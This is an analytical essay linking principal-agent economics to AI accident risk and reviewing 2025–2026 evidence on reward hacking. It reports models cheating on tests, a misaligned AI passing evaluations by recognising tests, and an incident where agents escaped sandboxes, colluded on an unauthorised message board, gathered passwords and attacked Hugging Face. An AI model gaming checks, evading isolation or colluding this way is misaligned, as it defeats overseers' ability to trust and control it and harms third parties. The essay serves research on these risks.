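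The value of the throne also matters. If it were worth 400 instead of 100, the average ruler would have to give the middling agent 40 to keep him loyal and would get only 30 in return, so he too would govern alone. An agent who is certain to win a coup will stay loyal only if he receives everything the throne is worth. Carlier and Davidson had this case in mind when they doubted that an AI system beyond the reach of the police and the army would gain much from cooperating.

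### Armies that could seize power

Hanson had advised Carlier and Davidson to compare strange future scenarios with strange things that have already happened. They noted that guards have assassinated national leaders and protectors have killed kings, and they thought these cases resembled many AI scenarios more closely than the usual agency model does. They recommended studying how rulers had tried to prevent such failures. Economists and political scientists had already begun to model this.

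Timothy Besley and James Robinson asked in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* (2010) how a civilian government can control its army. It can pay the soldiers well enough that they prefer their wages to a coup, or it can keep the army too weak to take over. Paying them works only if they believe the pay will continue, which is the same problem the dictator has with his vizier. Keeping the army weak may leave it unable to defend the country.

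Any army that can protect a government can also overthrow it, which seems to leave the government with a hard choice. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argued in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) that the usual reasoning is flawed, because an army that seizes power must then face the government's enemies itself, and may have weakened itself in the process.

Suppose a country is worth 100 to whoever rules it, and its army would win a coup 60% of the time. Without a foreign enemy, a coup is worth 60 to the army, so the government has to pay it 60 to keep it loyal. Now suppose there is a foreign enemy. A loyal army would defeat it 80% of the time, but an army that had just fought a coup would defeat it only half the time. A coup is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30. Because the army collects its wages only if the country survives, the government has to offer 30 / 0.8 = 37.5, which is still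 less than it would have to pay without the foreign threat.

In McMahon and Slantchev's account, the danger comes from a disagreement about the threat. If the government believes there is an enemy and pays 40, but the generals know there isn't one, they stage a coup because they can gain 60 from it. A strong agent can be safe when both sides see the situation the same way. The coup happens because the agent knows something the principal doesn't, which is also why the well-informed vizier was dangerous.

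It isn't clear that an AI system would face anything like the foreign enemy. It might if rival systems were ready to exploit the confusion, or if it depended on people to keep its power stations running. Without either constraint, it would be more like the army in peacetime, which has to be paid the full 60.

### A cleverer agent as a greater danger

In Egorov and Sonin's model, a more competent vizier is a greater threat to the same ruler in the same circumstances. An economics journal published the model eight years before Hanson claimed that researchers had not found smarter agents more problematic, so his claim is wrong if it covers everything economists have written on agents. He could restrict it to models with enforceable contracts, but then it would have little relevance to AI systems that nobody can restrain.

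Hanson's more general view holds up better. The ruler in these models rarely suffers the disaster, because he sees it coming and protects himself. In the first example, a ruler who hires a vizier with 70% accuracy or slightly less is never overthrown, and loses only the better service a cleverer vizier would have given him. But he stays safe by turning down the cleverest candidates, the opposite of what Hanson expected to be good for the child. To copy him, an AI developer would have to know how capable each system was and be willing to use a weaker one while competitors used the best.

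These models don't fill the gap that Carlier and Davidson identified either. The vizier knows more than the ruler about the plots, and the generals may know more than the government about the enemy, but the principals reason as well as their agents and know exactly what they fear. A ruler who can imagine a coup can hire a less capable minister, pay the army more or govern alone. The owner of Russell's ocean-cleaning machine has no such reason for caution, because the machine uses up the oxygen while doing what he asked.

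## Whether agency models can say anything about AI accidents

The owner of Russell's ocean-cleaning machine is ruined by one action he never considered, and an economist could write down his problem in a few lines. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson argued that doing so would teach us little about accidents. Their argument has five premises:

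1. An accident happens because the agent takes a harmful action that the principal has not thought of.
2. Nearly all agency models assume that the principal knows every action the agent can take, which rules out accidents from the start.
3. An economist can drop that assumption, but then has to make up the overlooked action and the damage it does.
4. Once the economist has done so, the harm follows immediately.
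5. Nobody knows what actions a superhuman system would have, so nobody knows what to put in the model.

They concluded that agency models provide little evidence for or against accidents, and probably never will. If they are right, the models support neither Hanson's argument that accidents are unlikely nor other people's fears of them.

### Garrett's climate example

Carlier and Davidson took their example from the microeconomist Daniel Garrett. A principal rewards an agent for meeting a carbon dioxide emissions target and believes that capturing carbon is the only way to meet it. She has not thought of a chemical reaction that would also meet the target but indirectly kill everyone.

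Suppose meeting the target is worth 20 to the principal and she offers a bonus of 8. Capturing carbon costs the agent 6. The reaction costs the agent only 1 but causes harm of 1,000.

| Agent's action | Agent's cost | Agent's gain | Principal's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Captures carbon | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Uses the unknown reaction | 1 | 7 | −988 |

With only the first two rows, the contract works well. The third row, which the economist added, makes it disastrous. Garrett also said that nobody should take the literature to mean that such perverse incentives cannot happen.

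Carlier and Davidson slightly misremembered the example when they described it to Garrett. Russell's machine has to make the oceans less acidic, not cut emissions. The correction does not affect the table, but it explains the harm better. The machine uses up the oxygen because its goal gives oxygen no value.

In the table's example, changing the size of the bonus would not help, because the reaction always costs the agent 5 less than capturing carbon. But the principal could prevent 1,000 of harm by deducting 6 from the agent's pay for any damage to the air. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has said that harmful actions "are easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective", and here a very small term would be enough, provided the principal thought to include it. Carlier and Davidson pointed out that if LeCun built a superintelligent system this way, he could not use any agency model to check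 whether he had included every term he needed.

### Objections to the argument

The economists whom Carlier and Davidson consulted thought that people learn little from a model whose conclusions follow so quickly. Hanson replied in the comments that the supply and demand model is useful even though its conclusions also follow quickly. Carlier and Davidson had already conceded that they might have found more disagreement by asking more economists.

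Supply and demand is useful largely because economists can measure its inputs. If they know how much less coffee people buy when the price rises, they can predict roughly what a tax on coffee would do. Nobody can measure the cost of an action that nobody has thought of, so economists cannot use Garrett's table to forecast an accident in the same way.

Some unawareness models, however, have conclusions that are hard to guess from their assumptions. In Auster and Pavoni's model, the agent hides the middle of the range and reveals the extremes, which few people would have predicted. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* explains where the principal's ignorance comes from. She infers what the agent can do from what he has done, so he can keep her from discovering an ability by never using it. He then does what she expects, and she never finds out that he misled her.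 This also limits the harm, because she has anticipated the action he takes.

Hanson also argued that real principals must overlook things all the time, so economists would have had good reason to model unawareness if models without it failed to explain a large share of real agency problems. He thought people who claim that unawareness matters for AI could either say that it will differ in kind or scale from the ordinary sort, or accept that modelling it would be a useful contribution. In the second case, he put a mild burden on them to produce the models.

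Carlier and Davidson chose the first. They agreed that the accident scenario involves unawareness on a far larger scale than usual, and that this break with past experience counts against the scenario. But they thought it follows fairly naturally from a sudden, massive gap in intelligence.

Garfinkel saw little reason to expect such a sudden gap. But a loss can also be large because the agent controls a lot. An employer who overlooks that a worker could falsify a sales record loses 500, whether the worker is slightly or vastly cleverer than she is. A system that runs a power grid could do much more damage by exploiting an equally ordinary oversight.

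The premise that accidents come from actions nobody has thought of also leaves out the developer who knows she has probably missed something. Carlier and Davidson thought this might be the more realistic case, and she may still deploy if competition is strong enough. Suppose deploying a system would bring a developer 50, and a disaster would cost her 1,000 and everyone else a million. She gains on average from deploying as long as the chance of disaster is below 5%. If holding back would let a rival take business worth 50 from her, that threshold rises to 10%. She would then deploy at a 9% chance of disaster, and everyone else's expected loss would be 90,000.

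This model does not need a description of the disaster, and it gives a clear lesson about competition. Carlier and Davidson thought it belonged to public economics, which studies harm to third parties, rather than to agency theory. Somebody must also estimate the chance of a disaster, and the developer cannot calculate that from a list of actions she knows is incomplete.

An economist doesn't always need to know the agent's actions, either. Carroll's landowner protects herself by preparing for the worst method the farmer could have. But her guarantee covers only what the contract measures, and Russell's catalyst damages something that nobody included in the goal.

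### A goal that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this kind of omission in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so giving up some of one attribute makes room for more of another. The person can change the world only through a robot, and the goal they give it can include only some of these attributes. The person knows only that the robot will keep raising its score on that goal towards the highest possible level.

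Suppose a town gives a machine the sole goal of improving the harvest, and the machine diverts water from the town's drinking supply to the fields. The first unit of water adds 8 to the value of the harvest, and each further unit adds half as much as the one before. Losing the first unit of drinking water harms the town by 1, and each further unit lost does twice as much harm as the one before.

| Units diverted | Gain from the harvest | Loss of drinking water | Town's net gain |
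|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 31 | −15.5 |
| 10 | 16 | 1,023 | −1,007 |

The machine helps at first, and a town that judged it by the first two units of water diverted would be pleased. But diverting more water always improves the harvest a little, so the machine keeps diverting more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens with any incomplete goal if two conditions hold. The first is that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is typically true when people value more of something less once they have plenty of it. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the goal can fall far enough. If both hold, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level, whatever method the robot uses.

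Both conditions matter. If every unit of water added 2 to the harvest and cost the town 1, the town would gain from every unit diverted, and the incomplete goal would do no harm. If the town had only four units to divert, it would end up no worse off than when it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a system that recommends content, has a much milder outcome. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but the system's goal includes only the first two. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, the total is 16. As the system improves its score, the total can rise to 20, with all four at 5, and then falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement each at about 7 and the other two at zero. The loss is small because, under this limit, pushing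 diversity or well-being below zero would not free up more resources.

This model is an answer to part of Carlier and Davidson's argument. The harm follows from what the person values, what the goal leaves out and how resources can be moved, so nobody has to make up a harmful action or know what actions a superhuman system would have. The model also does more than repeat its assumptions, because it isn't obvious in advance which combinations of these lead to ruin.

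Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell still assume that the goal leaves something out, but this is easier to defend than assuming a particular undiscovered chemical reaction. A developer can accept that her goal is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had argued that a perfect specification is routinely impossible, so AI researchers should plan for a lasting difference between a system's goal and what people want.

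The assumptions about the robot's power are harder to defend. In the model, the robot can keep trading one attribute for another until its score is as high as possible, and nobody stops it. A real system might run out of ways to improve its score long before it did much damage. The model shows the result of unlimited optimization, but not how much optimization a real system can do.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked for ways to prevent the loss. If the robot had to leave unchanged every attribute missing from its goal, any improvement in its score would also benefit the person. But they acknowledged that it is difficult to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

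The person could instead update the goal regularly. In the worst case this does not help, because the robot might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain before the first update. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. But if the robot never wastes resources, the person can benefit by always giving it the attributes that matter most at the time. After two units, for example, the town could tell the machine to protect the drinking water. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not stop them from changing its goal. The town also has to notice that its water is running low, which is easier than foreseeing every way a machine might use it up.

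### How much a developer would have to specify

LeCun might reply that developers can simply add the missing terms. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to calculate how much information a safe goal would need. They considered goals that score outcomes rather than the actions leading to them. A developer can use such a goal to reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but because the goal doesn't score the method, she may also reward one she would never have allowed.

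Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI system that maintains the software for a power grid. Its goal is to reduce outages and pass regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts part of the grid down when a sensor reading gets too high. The system therefore raises the limits at which the equipment reacts, and changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The grid has fewer outages but is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A developer who foresaw this could easily forbid it, but they argue that there are too many other possible failures for anyone to list.

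Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of robot. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, probably with terrible results for people. A result counts as catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set somewhere between these two outcomes. The danger in the model comes from competence, since random or simple behaviour is safe.

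In a simple version of the model, one in 1,000 possible outcomes is safe, and the developer wants the agent to choose a safe one at least half the time. She has to set the agent's goal before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent then learns which outcomes are attainable and picks the one that scores highest under that goal. The goal therefore has to work in about a million situations, each with its own set of attainable outcomes.

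Let *p* be the share of outcomes that are safe, *v* the required chance of a safe result and *a* the chance that a particular outcome is attainable. The goal must then contain at least this many bits of information about what the developer wants, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question:

(1/*a*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*p*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *p*))]

With these numbers, the part in square brackets is about 4, so the goal needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a manageable amount. If each outcome had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the minimum would be half a gigabyte.

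Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. They treat an outcome as the entire history of what the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to describe, and think a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of such histories. But the formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. The part in brackets would reach a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 16 trillion were safe. This is conceivable if nearly all possible histories are meaningless noise, but nobody has measured how rare safe outcomes are.

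The result also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Developers train systems on examples because the systems can generalise from them. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and consider a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equally good outcomes. They argue that the information required would still be enormous if similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. That seems doubtful for broad groups. "The atmosphere keeps its oxygen" covers a vast number of histories, and a capable agent could almost always bring about one of them. If the easiest group to reach were attainable half the time, the formula would give a requirement of only 8 bits.

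So the theorem leaves open whether developers can set a safe goal, but it shows that the answer depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how well a system generalises from what its developers tell it. It also provides a concrete model in which a more capable agent is more dangerous, which Hanson had asked for. The developer in this model is at a disadvantage because she has to set the goal before the agent has learned what it can achieve, not because she reasons poorly.

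Limiting the agent's capability can make it safe again. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, even a goal containing very little information can make an agent more useful than an untrained one, provided the agent does not pursue it too hard. Developers already do something similar when they stop training early or keep a system's behaviour close to an earlier version's. The proof shows that a suitable limit exists but not how to find it. It is also unclear how far the results apply to a system that stops learning before release, because such a system may not be maximizing any fixed goal.

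### An AI that refuses to build a stronger one

Formal models can also support a more optimistic view. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2017) argued that an AI system devoted to making paperclips might choose not to take over the world. But he did not think the usual remedies for agency problems could remove the risk of large-scale harm. He thought the only sure protection against a powerful agent was not to delegate to it at all.

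He used a model called a jungle economy, in which the strong take what they want from the weak instead of trading with them. If the paperclip AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it takes everything. But it starts with no power and has to use resources to gain more. It must first take enough from the weakest people to become able to take from stronger ones. If each increase in power brings in more resources than it uses up, the AI continues until it has everything.

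Gans then assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. This makes the paperclip AI a principal with its own agency problem. Gans says a principal has a control problem if the new AI has different interests, wants more than what the principal and those weaker than it possess, and is stronger than the principal.

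Suppose the paperclip AI can get enough metal for 10 paperclips by trading with people. A specialist could seize enough for 1,000, but it would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would use everything it seized to gain more power. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it leaves the specialist switched off and makes 10 by trading. It may still switch on AIs that do research, since these cannot take anything from it. Gans concluded that people cannot be worse off for having the paperclip AI, because it has to trade for what it wants.

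One objection is that the paperclip AI could tell the specialist to hand over whatever metal it seized. Gans answered that the specialist could never be sure it had seized enough, so it might go on gathering power indefinitely. He had no answer to the objection that an AI might make itself more powerful while keeping its original goal, and said his paper could not settle whether this is possible. Such an AI would not need a separate specialist and would have no reason to hold back.

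The result also depends on the standard assumption that the principal knows what its agent will do. The paperclip AI holds back because it foresees how the specialist would behave. If it overlooked the danger, it would switch the specialist on. Its restraint also would not prevent an accident like the one Russell describes. His ocean-cleaning machine does not need to overpower anyone, because nobody owns the oxygen it uses up.

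### Delegating to an AI that may be hostile

Economists have since begun to model principals who do not know whether an AI shares their aims. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) notes that economic theory had only recently taken up this problem. The AI in its model knows everything about which patients would benefit from a treatment. It wants either to help or to do as much harm as it can, and the designer does not know which.

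In their example, 40% of patients need the treatment. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, and treating someone who does not is worth −1. Without further information, it is best to treat nobody. The designer then lets the AI use a characteristic that 40% of patients have, and asks it how the characteristic relates to the need for treatment.

In the best case, the patients with the characteristic are exactly those who need treatment. A helpful AI tells the designer this, and she gains 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI could say that nobody with the characteristic needs treatment, but that two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie matches her records. She then treats the 60% without the characteristic, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient. If she weighs the best case against the worst, she should consult the AI only when she gives the best case a weight of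 more than 60%.

The designer can limit the damage by choosing a characteristic that few patients have. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment and 1% have the characteristic. The AI cannot persuade her to treat the other 99%, because she knows from her records that only about a quarter of them could need it. At most 1% of patients then get the wrong treatment, but the benefit from a helpful AI is just as small.

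This protection is attractive for a principal who knows less than her agent, because the designer does not have to guess how the AI might lie. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, also favour limited delegation. Trusting an AI with every decision requires its values to match the principal's almost perfectly, but trusting it in a particular context can be rational with a looser match.

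Fudenberg and Liang's limit works because medicine divides into many separate cases, and the designer can lose at most 1 on each. She knows the two available actions, treating and not treating, and how much she could lose from each. A developer cannot limit Russell's machine to 1% of patients, and she does not know that its catalyst is one of the options.

Testing could reveal such an option. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) considers a principal who can neither restrict an AI's options nor punish it, but can simulate the task and keep the AI from knowing whether it is in a test or doing the real task.

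Suppose she runs nine tests before using the AI and rejects it if it misbehaves in any of them. A misaligned AI that could recognise the tests would behave in all nine and then misbehave in the real task. If it can neither recognise the tests nor remember earlier ones, it has to misbehave with the same probability *p* every time. Its chance of passing all nine tests and then misbehaving in the real task is therefore (1 − *p*)⁹ × *p*, which is at most about 4%, when *p* is 10%. With 99 tests, the maximum is about 0.4%.

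The tests may also lead a misaligned AI to behave. If it values the harmful action at 100 and doing the real task honestly at 5, 20 tests are enough to make behaving every time its best plan. Chen and colleagues found that a principal who commits to a testing procedure can make both effects as strong as she likes by adding tests. If she cannot commit, tests can still screen out misaligned systems, but only if the AI has imperfect recall.

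An AI can cause an accident without hiding anything. Russell's machine would use its catalyst in a test just as it would in the ocean, so a single trial in a sealed tank could expose the problem. But the developer would have to measure the oxygen in the air above the water, because the machine would pass a test that measured only the water's acidity.

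## How often AI developers fail to foresee what their systems do

Models of accidents start with a developer who has overlooked something, but they include no estimate of how often that happens. Most of the available evidence is about AI systems that game their tasks, meaning they score well by doing something nobody wanted.

An unwanted action need not be an unforeseen one. The employer who lost 500 to a falsified sales record could have got there in any of three ways:

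- It had never occurred to her that a worker might falsify a record. To her, this is a *new kind* of action.
- She knew that workers falsify records, but had not noticed that this one could do it through the returns log. This is a *new instance* of a kind she knew.
- She had thought of the returns log, and either judged the trick too unlikely to worry about or never got round to an audit. This is a *known risk left open*.

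An employer is fully unaware only when she encounters a new kind of action. She can protect herself against new instances of a kind she already knows with a stock count, which exposes false sales whichever log the worker used. Ordinary models can already represent an employer who knows about a risk and leaves it unaddressed.

Whether an action is a new kind or another instance of a known kind depends on how broadly one describes it. "Scoring well in the wrong way" covers almost everything in the record, while a detailed enough description fits only one event. A practical test is whether a check designed for earlier cases would have caught the new one, as the stock count does.

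### The early record

Suppose a program breeds simulated creatures and keeps whichever travel furthest in ten seconds. Its programmer hopes for a creature that runs, but a very tall one that falls over may travel further than any with legs. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman and colleagues collected and fact-checked stories like this, which researchers in simulated evolution had long told one another. They knew of no earlier collection. In some of the stories, the evolving programs exploited bugs that their programmers did not know about.

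The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna combined several such lists into one and added cases that readers sent in. She introduced the combined list in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She looked for clear hacks, which satisfy the stated objective but defeat its purpose, and left out solutions that were merely poor. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compared these hacks to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that his food did too.

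Some of these cases were probably new kinds of action to the people who first saw them. But a developer who has read the lists knows that systems exploit bugs in simulators and loopholes in scoring rules, so a later example of either is at most a new instance of a known kind.

New kinds of action also look rare in any long record, because each kind is new only once. If 1,000 recorded cases fell into 20 kinds, and developers failed to foresee the first case of each kind, those first cases would still make up only 2% of the record.

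### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since begun to count how often language models game their tasks. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave early figures for OpenAI's model o3. The model gamed 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks, HCAST, but every run of one task in another set, RE-Bench. Across all of RE-Bench, gaming was more than 43 times as common as on HCAST. METR suggested that o3 may have gamed RE-Bench more often because it could read the entire scoring program there, or because the tasks were harder.

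It can be hard to tell gaming from an honest but odd solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by setting tasks that no honest program can pass. For example, they might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, then change the test to require that 7 not be prime. They told the models to follow the written description rather than the test, so any pass is a violation. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set based on realistic software repairs, but only 2.9% in a similar set of short programming problems.

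The instructions made a large difference. On another version of the short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and report a faulty test. Under the same strict instructions, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Instructions helped less in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. There, 57.1% of judgments classed the submitted solution as gaming, and asking the models to produce valid results lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

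Models also game tasks that don't involve programming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of which involve no code. In one, the model sorts a user's email and finds a message recommending that it be replaced with a better assistant. In another, it can reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it.

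Most of these figures are weak evidence of how often developers are surprised, because the researchers planted the shortcuts and so knew about them before any model took one. Gaming at these rates is a known risk to the researchers and to any developer who reads their work. *ImpossibleBench* comes closer to measuring surprise, since Zhong and colleagues set the task but left the method of cheating open. They found four methods, three of which complied with an instruction not to modify the tests but defeated its purpose. Those are new instances of cheating that a rule against one particular action fails to cover.

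People who were measuring something else provide better evidence of surprise. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) was looking for programming tasks of the right difficulty for training, and expected to see errors of reasoning. On 20 hard tasks, nearly every model also searched for an existing answer, although the test environment contained none. Gui thinks models learn this habit in training environments that accidentally include the answers. Earlier reports had described the same behaviour on public benchmarks, so this too was a new instance of a known behaviour. This is one researcher's study of a small set of tasks chosen for their difficulty, and the rates would not carry over to ordinary work.

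METR ran into the problem on a larger scale in June 2026, when it tried to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures ability by a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, so the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

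| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It had foreseen that models would cheat and had a rule for scoring it, but the rule could not produce a reliable estimate when a model cheated this much. OpenAI also knew about this risk but had not removed it. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reported on the day of the model's limited release that OpenAI had acknowledged instances of cheating in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies it.

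### Whether more capable systems game more

Carlier and Davidson expected a more intelligent system to think of more ways to reach its goal. If so, gaming might become more common as systems improve, though there is evidence on both sides.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The further-trained model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a complicated setting to cheat. Allowing a model more reasoning also tended to increase gaming, but only weakly, and for every model it reduced gaming in at least one setting.

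Zhong and colleagues likewise found that more capable models generally cheated more on the software repairs, but the newer models in Anthropic's Claude family cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports a similar decline among Anthropic's reasoning models as their ability increased. *SpecBench* (2026) compares a program's score on tests visible to the model with its score on hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. But a weak model can also produce such a gap without cheating, by writing a program that works only in simple cases, so some of the improvement may reflect greater competence rather than less cheating.

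Task difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzles, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, at five levels of difficulty. Most models gamed more as the puzzles became harder. Gui also found that attempts at gaming were rare on easy problems.

Suppose a model games 2% of the tasks it could solve honestly and 40% of those it could not. If it can solve half of a benchmark, it games 21% of it. A successor that is no more honest but can solve 90% of the same benchmark games only 5.8%. If the developer then gives the successor harder tasks, of which it can solve half, the rate returns to 21%. *EvilGenie* raises this possibility about its own results. Developers do give better systems harder work, so a falling rate on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence that the problem is going away. In tests covered by METR's *Progress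 Report* (2026), at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours involved cheating, which fits this explanation.

A developer can foresee that her system will game a fifth of its tasks, so a high rate of gaming does not show that she failed to predict its behavior. For accidents, it matters more whether better systems find actions further from those developers have considered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a change in that direction. Most of the gaming OpenAI sees still consists of simple shortcuts, but the methods have become more complex as its models have improved.

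### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents escaped the environments that were supposed to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents, which were meant to work separately, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack.

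OpenAI already knew that AI systems cheat, and in late May one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. But OpenAI seems not to have foreseen that hundreds of agents with separate tasks would organise themselves into a group that shared discoveries and divided up the work.

The way the agents organised themselves is the closest recent example of a new kind of action, though OpenAI had trained some of its models to work in teams and thinks the behaviour grew out of that training. The software flaws the agents exploited were new instances of a known kind, because a hacking test is meant to find out whether a model can discover such flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, treats GPT-5.6 Sol as highly capable in cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity,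 and an unreleased research model accounted for most of the rest.

Other parts of the incident came from known risks that OpenAI had not addressed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but did not run them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, and the outside inquiry did not examine safeguards. If it is roughly right, monitoring for familiar kinds of misbehaviour would also have caught the behaviour that was new.

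Task difficulty also mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The agents' motive fits poorly with the accident models, in which an agent takes a harmful action because it serves the goal best. Most of these agents had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They were wrong, and the attack did not improve their scores. A developer who knew every available action and correctly worked out which one scored best would still not have predicted the attack, because she would also have had to foresee the agents' mistake.

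Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might help the group. METR had found earlier in the year that agents often deceived people or overstepped limits to finish hard tasks, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of none that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. The July agents moved some way towards the influence-seeking that Christiano described, although their activity began as an attempt to pass a test.

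### What the record leaves out

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. To calculate how often such incidents happen, we would also need to know how many times agents ran without incident. Benchmarks report the number of runs, but their designers choose tasks that are likely to elicit misbehavior or failure, so the resulting rates don't describe ordinary use.

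Many surprises go unreported because, as Lehman and colleagues observed, researchers usually fix the bug, adjust the experiment and move on. Developers cannot rely on questioning their systems to find these cases, since AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

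Much of the evidence also comes from the developers. METR drew its incidents partly from system cards and from private reports by companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four participating companies could withdraw without an announcement and could remove confidential details. METR wrote that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor very relevant. OpenAI had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, though METR said it did not change its conclusions as a result. The July inquiry, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), had more access than most, with three investigators working inside OpenAI for a total of six days.

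Self-reporting is a particular problem for sorting surprises, because only the developer knows what she had thought of beforehand. She may call an action unforeseeable to avoid admitting that she ignored a warning, or call it a familiar problem to avoid admitting that she does not understand her system. Dated records are more reliable than recollections. Without the record of the sighting in late May, the message board would look much more like a new kind of action.

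The most serious gap in these lists is that they are poor evidence of how much harm a surprise could do, because everyone who compiled them had survived the surprises they recorded. If one surprise in 1,000 were ruinous, a list of 200 would still have about an 82% chance of containing no ruinous ones, so their absence from a list that long would be little reassurance. If a ruinous surprise left nobody to keep records, no surviving list would include one, whatever the true odds.
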